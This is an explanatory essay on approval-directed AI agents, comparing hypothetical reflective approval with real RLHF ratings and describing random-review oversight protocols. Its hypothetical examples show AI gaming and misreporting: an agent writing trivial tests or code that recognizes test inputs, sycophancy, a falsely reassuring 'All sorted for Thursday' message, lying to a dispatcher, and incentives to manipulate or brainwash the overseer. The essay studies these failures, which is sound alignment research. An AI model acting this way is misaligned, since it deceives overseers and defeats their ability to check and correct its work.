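# Idealized and actual approval in approval-directed agents

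## What an approval-directed agent is

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses each action by estimating how highly a particular overseer would rate it. The overseer may be a person, a group or another model. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in 2014, when most work on AI safety was about how to give agreeable goals to machines that pursue goals. He later helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF resembles the 2014 design in many ways, but a large difference is that its ratings come from real people with limited time, or from a model of those people, while the ratings in the 2014 design were hypothetical.

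### The rule

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of the 2014 essay, Christiano describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur predicts the ratings, so Hugh does not have to rate anything. The definition includes how long Hugh is supposed to think (a few hours, in the simplest version) and what help he has.

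Write V*(a) for the rating Hugh would give action a after ample thought, with good information and help. This is his reflective approval. Arthur's rule is then

choose the a that maximizes E[V*(a)],

where E, the expected value, is there because Arthur cannot be certain what Hugh would conclude. A goal-directed agent follows a different rule,

choose the a that maximizes E[U(outcome of a)],

where U is a score that its designers have attached to states of the world.

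Suppose Hugh's kitchen tap leaks and he asks for a repair by Friday. A goal-directed assistant whose utility function U is 1 if the tap is dry by Friday and 0 otherwise compares its options only by the probability that the tap will be dry by then. Phoning the plumber Hugh used last year gives 0.80. Booking five firms for the same morning and turning four away at the door gives 0.97. Falsely telling a dispatcher that water is pouring through a neighbour's ceiling gives 0.99, so the assistant tells the lie. The designers can add penalties for lying and wasted call-outs, but the assistant will ignore anything they leave out of U.

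Arthur has the same three options and ranks them by Hugh's rating. Hugh would give the phone call perhaps 0.9, the five bookings 0.2 and the lie less than that, so Arthur phones the plumber. Nobody had to write a rule about dispatchers, because Hugh already takes the lie into account when he rates the action. A good enough U would have produced the same phone call, but the two designs act differently when somebody has made a mistake.

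The line between judging an action and judging its outcome is less sharp than the two formulas suggest. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano describes a chess player who has preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (keeping the bishop), the result of the game, and what a win would do for a research team's reputation. Approval-direction works at the narrow end of that range. Christiano says he does not know where in the range the important differences arise.

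Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully, because Arthur averages over the ratings Hugh might give. In Christiano's example, Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Hugh can avoid this by rating a needless detour only slightly below 1. If he gives 0.995 to a detour round a sound bridge, and still gives 0 to crossing an unsound one, the detour has an expected rating of just over 0.995 and Arthur takes it. Or Hugh can judge the decision by what Arthur knew, and give a crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew it was safe. Christiano recommends doing both.

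### Why approval rather than goals

One argument for the design is that it lets designers lock in very little. A machine with the wrong goal may never correct it by itself, and Christiano has the same worry about less visible choices, such as a bad decision theory or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. When something happens that Arthur's designers did not foresee, Arthur does what Hugh would most approve of, so they can leave the question open until it comes up.

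The same holds for Arthur's own design. An agent that pursues X generally has reason to keep pursuing X, and so to resist anyone who would change it. Arthur judges a change to its decision procedure like any other action, by the rating Hugh would give it. It will make a repair, search for flaws, accept a wiser overseer in Hugh's place, or even stop being approval-directed if Hugh would approve.

Mistakes should also be milder. In Christiano's example, Hugh feels apathetic and rates everything superficially, so the agent is lackadaisical, and people notice and fix it. A machine with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a motive to hide the error. Arthur also does not need a detailed model of Hugh to avoid the worst actions, since even a very crude one predicts that Hugh would not approve of being killed. Christiano describes a wide crater of good-enough behaviours around the right one.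 An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and not manipulate the answer, which eventually leads it to the right behaviour.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) follows a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski and compares two agents' incentives to manipulate a human, Hugh. The first agent acts to get a high evaluation from Hugh later, so it gains by deceiving or brainwashing him. The second submits its plans to Hugh as he is now. It drops the plan "Brainwash Hugh" because today's Hugh would rate it very low, even though the brainwashed Hugh would be delighted.

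The arguments about lock-in and correction are stronger than the one about mild failure. They follow almost directly from the rule, provided that Arthur predicts Hugh well and Hugh recognizes improvements. Whether failures are mild depends on what kind of mistake Hugh makes. A Hugh who is careful about nearly everything but badly wrong about a few actions is more dangerous than an apathetic Hugh who is vague about everything, because Arthur takes the action with the highest rating, which may well be one of those few. Christiano noted in 2014 that Hugh might rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and that an agent that maximizes his approval might find that action and take it. The remedy in the Arbital essay is to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, so that searching for Hugh's errors would itself be a step Hugh disapproves of. Christiano wrote that the most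 important question for later research was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent that way without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

### The weaker of two abilities

The drawback of the design is that Arthur does only what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, for example, Arthur plays moves that Hugh would judge to be good, which may be worse than the moves an optimal program would play. If Hugh could not see the point of a sacrifice even after long study, Arthur does not play it, even when its own calculations favor it.

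A real example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study training on an overseer's forecasts. They judge that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with their method, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts.

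Hugh has reasons to use Arthur instead of doing the work himself, partly because the rating is hypothetical. One Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs and spend the day on the beach, as Christiano puts it. The hypothetical Hugh can also think for longer than any real decision would justify, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants, some of whom may be earlier versions of Arthur. He can also judge smaller pieces of work. If Hugh rates the choice of which lines of play to examine next, rather than the final move, many sensible small choices can together produce a player much stronger than he is.

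Christiano therefore thinks the overseer need only be close to the agent in ability. It is fine if a person takes days to evaluate a decision that the agent makes in seconds. Byrnes is less sure that this covers the cases people care about most. An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology may devise a plan that relies on concepts no living person has, and then predicting what the current overseer would say is of little use. Extra time helps Hugh only if he could use it to reach the understanding he needs, and the rule doesn't guarantee that he could.

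### Training on ratings

Developers cannot yet consult the Hugh of the 2014 essay, but they can collect ratings and train on them, usually with reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an agent as having a policy, a function that maps each situation to probabilities over actions. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. In RLHF, the reward is a proxy for what people prefer.

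People are too slow to supply every reward. Byrnes estimates that an agent whose plans all needed evaluation might require billions or trillions of evaluations. Developers therefore train a second model to stand in for the raters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual method. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the second model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. It can then score answers that no person has read. Engineers call it a reward model. The term here is "learned approval model", because the score represents an overseer's opinion of an action.

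Training can credit an action with more than its own rating. Call each action that receives its own rating a step. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step according to the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the step itself, the later terms are the rewards for the steps that follow, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later ones count. Myopic training puts γ at 0, so that each step stands or falls by its own rating. The agent need not become short-sighted as a result. If the overseer gives high ratings to steps that will be useful later, the agent learns to take them, but the foresight then comes from the overseer. This is much closer to Arthur, who also picks each action on that action's rating alone.

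The choice of γ matters because of reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program, with a rating for each step. The second rating depends on how many of the agent's own tests the program passes. If the agent writes thorough tests, it might get 0.8 for the tests and 0.6 for the program. If it writes trivial tests, it might get 0.7 and 1.0. With γ at 1, the agent learns to write trivial tests because they earn a higher total, 1.7 rather than 1.4. With γ at 0, it learns to write thorough tests because only the first rating affects how it writes them, and thorough tests earn 0.8 rather than 0.7.

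The trivial tests are an instance of multi-step exploitation, in which an earlier action sets up a high score for a later one. Myopic training removes the reward for the set-up, but it does not prevent single-step exploitation, in which one action by itself wins approval that it would lose on reflection. For example, the same programming agent could, without any planning, write code at the second step that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief because users like agreement, is also single-step exploitation. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot fix such cases. They expect single-step exploitation to be easier to detect than multi-step exploitation, as long as designers keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

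*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains that neither myopic training nor an overseer's approval is enough alone. A myopic agent that still receives reward from its environment can stumble on a hack that is rewarded immediately, and an agent that plans over many steps can manipulate the approval signal. Combining the two addresses multi-step plans, but the agent can still take a single action that looks better to the overseer than it is.

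### Two kinds of approval

Actual approval, V(a), is the rating that a real person or a learned approval model gives action a in training or use. The approval error, e(a) = V(a) − V*(a), is positive when this rating is higher than the one Hugh would give after ample thought.

A uniform error does no harm. If a generous rater adds 0.1 to everything, the order of the actions stays the same and so does the agent's choice. The trouble comes from errors that differ between actions. Let b be the action with the highest reflective approval and c the action with the highest actual approval, which is the one an agent that has fully learned to maximize V will take. Since V(c) is at least as large as V(b), substituting V − e for V* gives

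V*(b) − V*(c) ≤ e(c) − e(b).

The left side is how much Hugh loses, by his own considered standard, when the agent follows the quick rating. This loss is at most the amount by which the rater overrates c relative to b.

In the tap example, the usual plumber has a booking form but has not confirmed a time, and Arthur must report to Hugh. An honest message ("requested, not yet confirmed") gets 0.8 from a hurried rater and 0.8 on reflection. The message "All sorted for Thursday" gets 0.95 from the hurried rater and 0.3 from anyone who checks. An agent that maximizes V sends the second message. Hugh loses 0.5, which is within the bound of 0.65. The agent causes this loss with one sentence in one step, without a long-term plan.

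Every advantage that Christiano claimed for Arthur in 2014 is a claim about an agent that maximizes V*, but the agents that developers train learn from V. This difference matters very little if the two ratings nearly agree on every action the agent might take. If they disagree on even a few actions that the agent can find, always taking the action with the highest rating, the rule that made Arthur look safe, also leads the agent to those actions.

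Since 2014, Christiano has grown more worried about how developers train AI. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid because, they said, it rewards a system for a high score and does not teach it to help. In an interview the same month, summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

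## What "approval after reflection" means

Arthur's rule depends on V*, the rating Hugh would give an action after ample thought, but Christiano did not settle how much thought is ample. The 2014 Arbital essay contains at least three standards. In the question Christiano imagines asking a question-answering machine, Hugh understands the current situation and has a few hours to decide how good the action is, from 0 to 1. In the passage on why anyone would want such an agent, Hugh thinks for a very long time, and a few lines later he also has computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

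Hugh would catch different mistakes under each standard. With a few hours, he could check the message "All sorted for Thursday" by ringing the plumber, and learn that nobody has confirmed a time. If the action is signing a contract under foreign law, he could read the contract in a few hours but would need months to learn the law. Assistants and computers would allow work that no single person could finish, such as reading ten million lines of code before approving a change to one of them. Hindsight would give Hugh information that Arthur could not have had when it acted, and researchers disagree about whether he should have that information.

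### Why a hypothetical rating takes no time

Hugh doesn't have to do any of this thinking, because Arthur only predicts its result. The few hours are part of the question Arthur answers, so changing them to years would take none of Hugh's time. Christiano imagines an Arthur that makes billions of small decisions each second. At one billion decisions per second and three hours of thought for each, Hugh would need more than 340,000 years to do the thinking for one second of Arthur's decisions.

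Longer thought makes the answer harder to predict. Most people could guess what a friend would say about a job offer after an evening's thought, but not after forty years of thinking about the nature of work. Arthur averages over all the answers it considers possible. If it has little idea what Hugh would conclude, its expected ratings for different actions move closer together and help it less in choosing between them.

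The less an agent can understand, the more precisely its designers must define Hugh's reflection. If the agent can assign a probability to any sentence of ordinary English, they can describe Hugh and his few hours of reflection in English, and substitute a wiser overseer by rewording the description. If it can handle only mathematically exact statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x", they have to write Hugh's reflection as an algorithm. Christiano had sketched definitions of this second kind but was "pretty hesitant" about them. He expected real systems to fall between these extremes, sharing some human concepts but not all.

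### Judging an action and judging a future

A goal-directed agent needs a utility function over whole futures, and the obvious way to get one from Hugh is to ask how much he would like each future on reflection. Christiano's 2015 follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction*, argues that this would take an extreme kind of reflection. The future may last billions of years and contain worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To evaluate it, Hugh would probably have to learn more than humanity now knows, become a radically different and wiser person, and settle every open question about what kind of society he wants.

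Christiano thinks that to judge an action, Hugh needs to know "everything that AI system knows — and nothing more". In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. People could find out which with enough investigation, but for an approval-directed agent to choose well, they only have to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think.

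Suppose Arthur has weighed the boxes and concludes that A holds the diamond with probability 0.7. If Hugh has the same evidence and thinks for at least as long, he rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and Arthur takes A. If Hugh has instead looked inside, he will rate the right box 1 and the other 0. Arthur doesn't know which is which, so it still expects a rating of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and Hugh's extra knowledge doesn't change its choice.

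This follows from a general rule of probability. Let p be Arthur's probability that the diamond is in A, and q the probability Hugh would reach with Arthur's evidence and any amount of further evidence. Provided that Arthur considers Hugh's reasoning sound,

E[q | Arthur's evidence] = p.

If Arthur expected Hugh's extra evidence to push the probability up on average, it should already have raised its own.

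The equation fails if Hugh knows less than Arthur. Say Hugh has not seen the weights, and believes on other grounds that B is the better bet, at 0.6. Arthur correctly predicts Hugh's rating and takes B. It then finds the diamond 30 per cent of the time, when it could have found it 70 per cent of the time. So Christiano's standard sets a minimum for the overseer, which rises with the agent's knowledge. For a chatbot that books plumbers, a few hours of reflection is enough. But an agent that has read all of molecular biology may know things Hugh could not absorb in a few hours, or even a few years. This is why Christiano considers it a key question whether AI assistants can help people understand everything their AI systems understand.

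Some important judgments need very little reflection, however capable the agent. Christiano discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers taking the user's brain apart to learn more about what the user wants. Hugh can reject that in a second. He also doesn't need a theory of the good future to decide that an agent should switch off when he firmly tells it to, even if it believes it could serve him better by staying on.

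### What the rating has to measure

The diamond example is unusually simple because only the diamond is at stake. In Christiano's bridge example, Hugh's extra knowledge does harm if he rates the best action 1 and all others 0, because Arthur then drives across despite the 1 per cent chance of collapse.

Adding a third option, stopping to inspect the bridge, makes the fault easier to see. A Hugh who already knows whether the bridge is sound never considers inspection the best action, because Arthur should cross if it is sound and go round if it is not. Inspection therefore gets 0 in both cases, though any sensible driver would inspect. Suppose instead that Hugh rates each action by how good its result is. He gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge and 0 for driving onto an unsound one. A detour gets 0.995 if the bridge is sound and 1 if it is not. An inspection gets 0.998 either way, because it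 takes a few minutes.

| Arthur's action | Expected rating if Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest | Expected rating if Hugh rates by result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Take the detour | 0.01 | 0.99505 |
| Inspect first | 0 | 0.998 |

The numbers have to be quite precise. If p is now the chance of collapse, a detour beats an immediate crossing only when Hugh rates a needless detour above

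(1 − 2p) / (1 − p),

which is about 0.99 when p is 1 per cent. A Hugh who gives a needless detour 0.9, which sounds lenient enough, makes the detour worth 0.901 in expectation and sends Arthur over the bridge. The rating has to reflect how much worse a collapse is than a late arrival, and on a scale from 0 to 1 this squeezes most everyday differences into the top hundredth.

Hugh avoids that difficulty if he rates the decision by what Arthur knew. He then rates inspecting 1 whenever Arthur is unsure of the bridge, and Arthur does not have to guess what Hugh knows about it. To rate this way, Hugh must know that Arthur's estimate was 1 per cent, and preferably why. Christiano suggests giving the hypothetical Hugh enough time to study Arthur's thoughts, or having him approve only of changes to Arthur's thinking that people can follow. He also suggests that when the stakes are high, the hypothetical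 Hugh should sometimes give the best rating to consulting the real Hugh, even if Arthur has predicted the real Hugh's wishes correctly. If Arthur learns to ask in those cases, it will also ask when it is wrong about what Hugh wants.

Philosophers ran into a similar problem when they tried to define what is good for a person as whatever that person would want if fully informed. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the session times is a good idea for that person, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and wouldn't want to look them up. Several philosophers therefore use Ideal Advisor theories, which ask what an ideal version of a person would advise the actual person to pursue. Hugh acts as an ideal advisor when he rates Arthur's actions by what Arthur knew.

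### Approval as indirect normativity

Christiano relates his design to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means describing what is good by describing how to find it out. A well-known example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), a proposal in which a machine acts on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown further together.

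In a comment on crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky explains the appeal of describing human values indirectly. Human values are complicated, so anyone who lists them is likely to forget one, and an indirect description should cover what its designers forgot. For example, a person might reach for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. A machine that copies the person's decision would hand over the bleach, but one that models the decision, replaces the mistaken belief with its own better knowledge and reruns the decision would fetch water, even if nobody had written a rule about bleach.

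Yudkowsky also warns against definitions that sound right but don't help a programmer, who needs one that a computer could at least approximate. Telling a chess program that a good move is a wise, well-informed move that nobody will later regret does not help it play. "What Hugh would approve of on reflection" is open to the same complaint until somebody specifies how long he reflects and with what help. By contrast, a machine can try to predict "the number Hugh would write down after three hours at his desk".

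Christiano's design requires less of the first overseer than coherent extrapolated volition requires of humanity. A simple Hugh oversees a simple Arthur, and the two improve together. Christiano expected this process to reach the right result if the early overseers approve of handing over to better ones and can recognize improvements. The second condition is demanding, and most of the philosophical objections to idealization are reasons to doubt that early overseers can meet it.

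### What long thought does to the thinker

Christiano raised one of these objections himself in the Arbital essay. Thinking for a very long time might lead Hugh to surprising answers because it could change him. For example, after a thousand years alone with a question, he may care less about the world he left.

Hugh may also decide, with some reason, that he is living in a simulation. If Arthur makes its predictions by running a detailed model of Hugh, then nearly every Hugh who has unlimited time to rate an action is a model. A Hugh who believes this might consider whoever is running the simulation, or his own comfort inside it, when he rates actions. The researcher Wei Dai has similarly suggested that idealized humans might look after themselves at the expense of the real people they stand in for.

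Christiano responds by keeping the reflection short. He doubts that a few hours would move Hugh's values or beliefs far from what they are in real life, and a shorter period leaves less time for unanticipated lines of thought. He suspects that in practice designers could specify a few hours at Hugh's own desk "under completely normal conditions".

Limiting reflection to a few hours deals well with changes of value, since people spend that long on decisions every day and usually keep the same values. It also reduces the worry about simulation, but doesn't remove it. Hugh could still reason that he is probably a model, especially if he knows how Arthur works, though he would probably rate the plumber's message as usual before giving that possibility much thought. However, Hugh cannot learn molecular biology in a few hours, so the limit that preserves his values may not let him know everything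 Arthur knows.

### Why idealize at all

If Hugh's opinion decides what Arthur should do, why should anyone prefer his considered opinion to the one he has now? David Enoch raised this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005) about philosophical theories on which something is good for a person because that person would want it under ideal conditions.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out Enoch's argument before replying to it. People who want to know the time have reason to put a fresh battery in their watch, because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. Improving Hugh's judgment makes sense in the same way if there is an independent fact about which action is good. But the theories Enoch criticizes hold that there is no such fact apart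 from what the person would want. Their defenders therefore cannot justify idealization in this way, and Enoch suspects that they idealize only to avoid the embarrassing implications of relying on actual desires.

Sobel replies that the person does have an independent fact to learn, which is what the option would be like. A careful ice-cream taster clears the palate between flavours and varies their order to get an accurate impression of each, without presupposing which is best. Similarly, a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she has imagined and not the one she would get. Her informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. His original article had already allowed an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise how people think about value.

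Sobel's reason for idealizing applies to most of the changes that a few hours at a desk would make to Hugh's ratings. Whether the plumber confirmed a time is a question of fact. Hugh lowers his rating of "All sorted for Thursday" because he has found out what the message was, and his views about honesty have not changed. The difficult cases are those in which reflection changes what Hugh wants.

Those cases also weaken the argument from the two boxes. Arthur's expectation of q equals p because both numbers estimate the same thing, the location of the diamond. If further reflection changes Hugh's values, and no fact determines which values are right, his later ratings are not better estimates of what his earlier ratings estimated. Extra reflection is then no longer harmless, and designers have to decide how much they want.

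### Too much information

Theories that idealize without limit face another problem. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable because a fully informed person would have to know what every possible life is like, and living some lives makes it impossible to experience others. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had a few first kisses cannot find out what another would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

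One way around this would be to have the ideal advisor live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. As crazy88 and the co-author recount, Sobel objected that remembering a life from the outside may be very different from living it, and that the procedure might drive the advisor mad. He also noted that the advisor's outlook changes over time, so there are really many advisors, who may disagree. And an advisor used to an idealized state might conclude that a person living an ordinary life would be better off dead.

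Connie Rosati attacked the same theories a few months later. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes two of her arguments. The first is that people may not care what their advisor wants. A blunt man's advisor has to feel empathy to understand how the man hurts his friends, but the man has none and may be unmoved by what an empathetic version of him would prefer. The second is that no coherent advisor could compare all the lives open to a person. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different kind of personality from fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness, and an advisor who could do both would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

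Norlin is not convinced by the second argument, since Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He also points out that both arguments are about knowing everything there is to know, so they don't apply to a milder theory based on what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

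That is close to Christiano's Hugh at his desk, and most of these objections do not apply to him. Hugh does not have to live any other lives, so he needs no amnesia, and three hours with a contract will not convince him that ordinary people would be better off dead. He is also recognizably the person whose approval Arthur wants, so he is likely to care about what his slightly better-informed self cares about. The objections do apply to a Hugh who thinks for a million years with a staff of thousands.

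A design for an agent doesn't have to meet the standard of a theory of value, which must give the right answer in every conceivable case because it defines what is good for someone. Writing about coherent extrapolated volition, crazy88 and a co-author argue that a method of finding out what people value can be useful without being perfect. They consider a parliament of simulated versions of a person, drawn from different times and different paths of development, which vote and trade. They think this parliament escapes three of Sobel's four objections, though perhaps not the one about being better off dead. Similarly, V* can be useful without defining the good, as long as it is a better guide than a hurried rating.

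### Which Hugh

Using a person's idealized approval as a guide requires choosing a particular way to idealize them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) asks what could make one way of idealizing a person correct. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human can understand, and thinks it would be a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

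More ordinary cases raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may consider it a kind of brainwashing before reading it, but will call it enlightening afterwards. Someone has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and the facts in it do not settle that. The order in which a person reads books and meets people may also matter, so that two equally careful reflections reach different conclusions.

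Carlsmith considers letting people's own views decide how to idealize them. But people have conflicting views about how to form their views, and the method they currently prefer may be mistaken. Appealing to the method they would choose once idealized is circular, and nearly any method can pass that test, since someone who has been brainwashed may well approve of the brainwashing. There is also no natural place to stop. If he should defer to ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years, Carlsmith asks, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? Perhaps all reasonable methods converge, in which case more reflection would not change a person's considered judgment, but he does not think convergence is guaranteed. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, likewise argues that idealization produces too many ideal selves to yield definite advice, and then proposes a remedy.

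Christiano acknowledged in *Abstract approval-direction* that defining reflection is tricky. He prefers to specify an explicit procedure and accept its answer, rather than infer what Hugh "really wants" from his behaviour with the errors taken out. A few hours at a desk is such a procedure. It removes much of the indeterminacy, because two reflections have so little time to diverge, but not all of it. Hugh may rate the same action 0.6 or 0.7 depending on his mood, and the designers still have to choose where he reflects, for how long and what he may read. Any sensible choice gives nearly the same answer for the plumber's message, but if Arthur asks how to weigh animals' suffering against people's convenience, the reading list could determine the answer.

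Carlsmith finds a modest ideal most useful. He sometimes consults an imaginary ghost of himself, which has unlimited time and can look anywhere in the world, but is not much smarter than he is and cannot modify its own mind. He trusts it more because it is so ordinary, but he treats it as an adviser he may overrule. He concludes that people have to make some choices about their values themselves, without deferring to a hypothetical self. If he is right, Arthur's designers will have to make some of these choices however they specify V*.

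### An overseer who starts out corrupted

All of this assumes that Hugh's values are uncorrupted when he begins to reflect. Wei Dai has questioned that assumption since December 2018, in posts that LessWrong lists under *Human-AI Safety*. People's values may fail in situations unlike those they developed in, and clever enough persuasion may change those values without anyone noticing. An approval-directed agent would not plan to brainwash Hugh, because he would currently disapprove. But a political movement, a rival's AI, or years of conversation with agreeable machines might still corrupt his values. Arthur would then accurately predict what Hugh would say after careful thought, but that answer would reflect the corrupted values.

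Dai prefers to protect people by having the AI start early on working out what they would conclude if they could reflect in a safe environment. Waiting until people visibly contradict one another would not work, because they could all be corrupted in the same direction. An AI that defers to an idealized version of its users might later undo damage done to the real users, but it probably would not undo damage that came before the idealization.

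One critic would often trust the real people in a situation more than idealized people who reason about it from somewhere safe and familiar. If Hugh reflects in a quiet room, he may never learn what people in a flooded town learned from living through the flood. A defender of idealization replied that the idealized person can choose to have any experience that would improve his views. But this works only if he recognizes which experiences he is missing and has time to have them, and a few hours is not enough.

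Christiano's short reflection helps least here. A few hours may be enough for Hugh to notice that he was tired or that a salesman flattered him. But if his values have shifted over several years, he will reason from the shifted values and find nothing wrong. Designers could instead ask Arthur to predict what the Hugh of five years ago would approve of, but that Hugh would first have to catch up on five years of news, and someone would have to choose what he reads.

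## How hypothetical approval became a score that can be collected

Even a perfect definition of Hugh's reflection would not give a learning program any data to learn from. In supervised learning, a program fits a model to examples paired with answers. For Arthur, each example would be an action paired with the rating Hugh gave it after hours of thought. These ratings don't exist, because Hugh's hours of thought about each action are hypothetical.

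Christiano's original 2014 essay on Arbital describes a version of Arthur that can learn only from labelled examples. Hugh enters a rating whenever he likes, and Arthur takes the action it expects Hugh to rate highest, if he rates it at all. Christiano felt "less comfortable" with this version than with one that could read a description of Hugh in English, and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

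A year later he preferred supervised learning. It settles who the overseer is (whoever enters the ratings), and it turned a speculative design into one that people could build with existing methods. But in *Abstract approval-direction* he conceded that it comes with "limited reflection", since someone has to actually do the reflecting if the ratings are to serve as training data. He had in mind "relatively short (e.g. week-long) interactions between humans and existing AI systems", and called it a big open question whether these would leave a person well enough informed to judge an AI's decisions.

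A week is longer than the few hours at a desk that Christiano had suggested for the hypothetical Hugh, but a real overseer has to spend it. The overseer can use only the AI systems that already exist, and someone has to pay for the time.

### Rating a few actions at random

To limit the human effort required, Christiano proposed that people review very few decisions. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a machine that, before each action, flips a coin that comes up heads perhaps once in 100,000 flips. The machine consults a person only on heads, and the person may answer long after the machine has acted. Whether the coin comes up heads or tails, the machine predicts what the person would say if it came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

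The rating is still hypothetical for nearly every decision, but occasionally a person actually gives one, which leaves a record to train on. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. In the summary of his Future of Life Institute grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, Christiano argued that direct human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable.

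The probability of review cannot fall to zero, because reviewers need practice and the machine needs data. A weak machine may have to query reviewers often, but a more capable one needs less data. For example, from the request "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that the speaker would object to dropping them, without needing many examples of dropped boxes.

Choosing the cases at random also keeps them representative of the situations the system meets in use. Developers usually label data, train a system on it and then release the system, which may meet situations unlike any in the data. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends instead drawing the labelled cases from the system's own decisions, after it has made them. If the system cannot predict which decisions will be drawn, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the others, so a system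 that behaves well on them should behave well in general.

### The 2015 protocol

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns these ideas into a procedure for two learning programs, A and B. Program A proposes actions, as Arthur does, and program B looks for bad proposals. Each learns to choose the outputs that earn it the highest score.

1. A proposes an action, such as sending Hugh the message "All sorted for Thursday".
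2. With probability 99 per cent, the system takes the action and moves on. Nobody scores it.
3. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the system asks B whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
4. If B challenges, the system notifies the overseer, who may start any number of further approval-directed agents to find faults in the proposal and weigh them.
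5. The overseer gives A +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B +1 or −1 for the challenge.
6. The system drops the action and asks A for another.

B should challenge whenever it thinks the overseer is more likely than not to uphold the challenge. If B believes this will happen with probability p, its expected score for challenging is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, compared with 0 for staying silent. In the plumber's case, B might point out that nobody has confirmed a time. A helper then finds the unanswered booking form, and A gets −1. The helpers follow the same procedure as A, except that B always has the chance to challenge them.

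With so few reviews, A might seem to have every reason to take its chances. Consider an employee who pads expense claims by £50 each, when auditors check 1 per cent of claims and fine offenders £1,000. On average a padded claim brings in

0.99 × £50 − 0.01 × £1,000 = £39.50,

so padding pays. A's situation is different because unreviewed actions never enter its training data. A false message that slips through 99 times earns nothing on those occasions, and −1 on the hundredth if B challenges it. A also has to choose before the draw, so it cannot save its good behaviour for the reviews. Rare reviews make A learn more slowly, but they do not make bad actions more attractive.

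The overseer scores A's proposals only when B challenges them, so A learns from a non-random sample. If B overlooks a certain kind of bad action, the overseer never scores it. The overseer could close this gap by also scoring some proposals that B lets pass, but this would require more reviews.

The overseer's total review time is the number of actions, times the fraction reviewed, times the hours per review. Reviewing 10,000 actions for three hours each would take 30,000 hours, about fifteen years of full-time work. Reviewing a 1 per cent sample would take 300 hours, less than two months, but would produce only 100 ratings. In the same time, the overseer could produce 18,000 ratings of one minute each. A developer whose model needs many examples has a strong reason to choose the short ratings.

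### What Christiano hoped would be true

Christiano set a high standard for the protocol. Whenever developers can automate a task with some amount of resources, an approval-directed agent should do it with not much more, and in a way its overseer would want. He thought meeting this standard depended on three hopes, which he called explicability, efficacy and soundness.

Explicability means that an AI system can justify its choices nearly as well as it can make them. The explanations must be rigorous enough for a listener to tell correct actions from incorrect ones. Christiano admitted that this would be hard to achieve. It is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to make it explain a particular movement of its motors.

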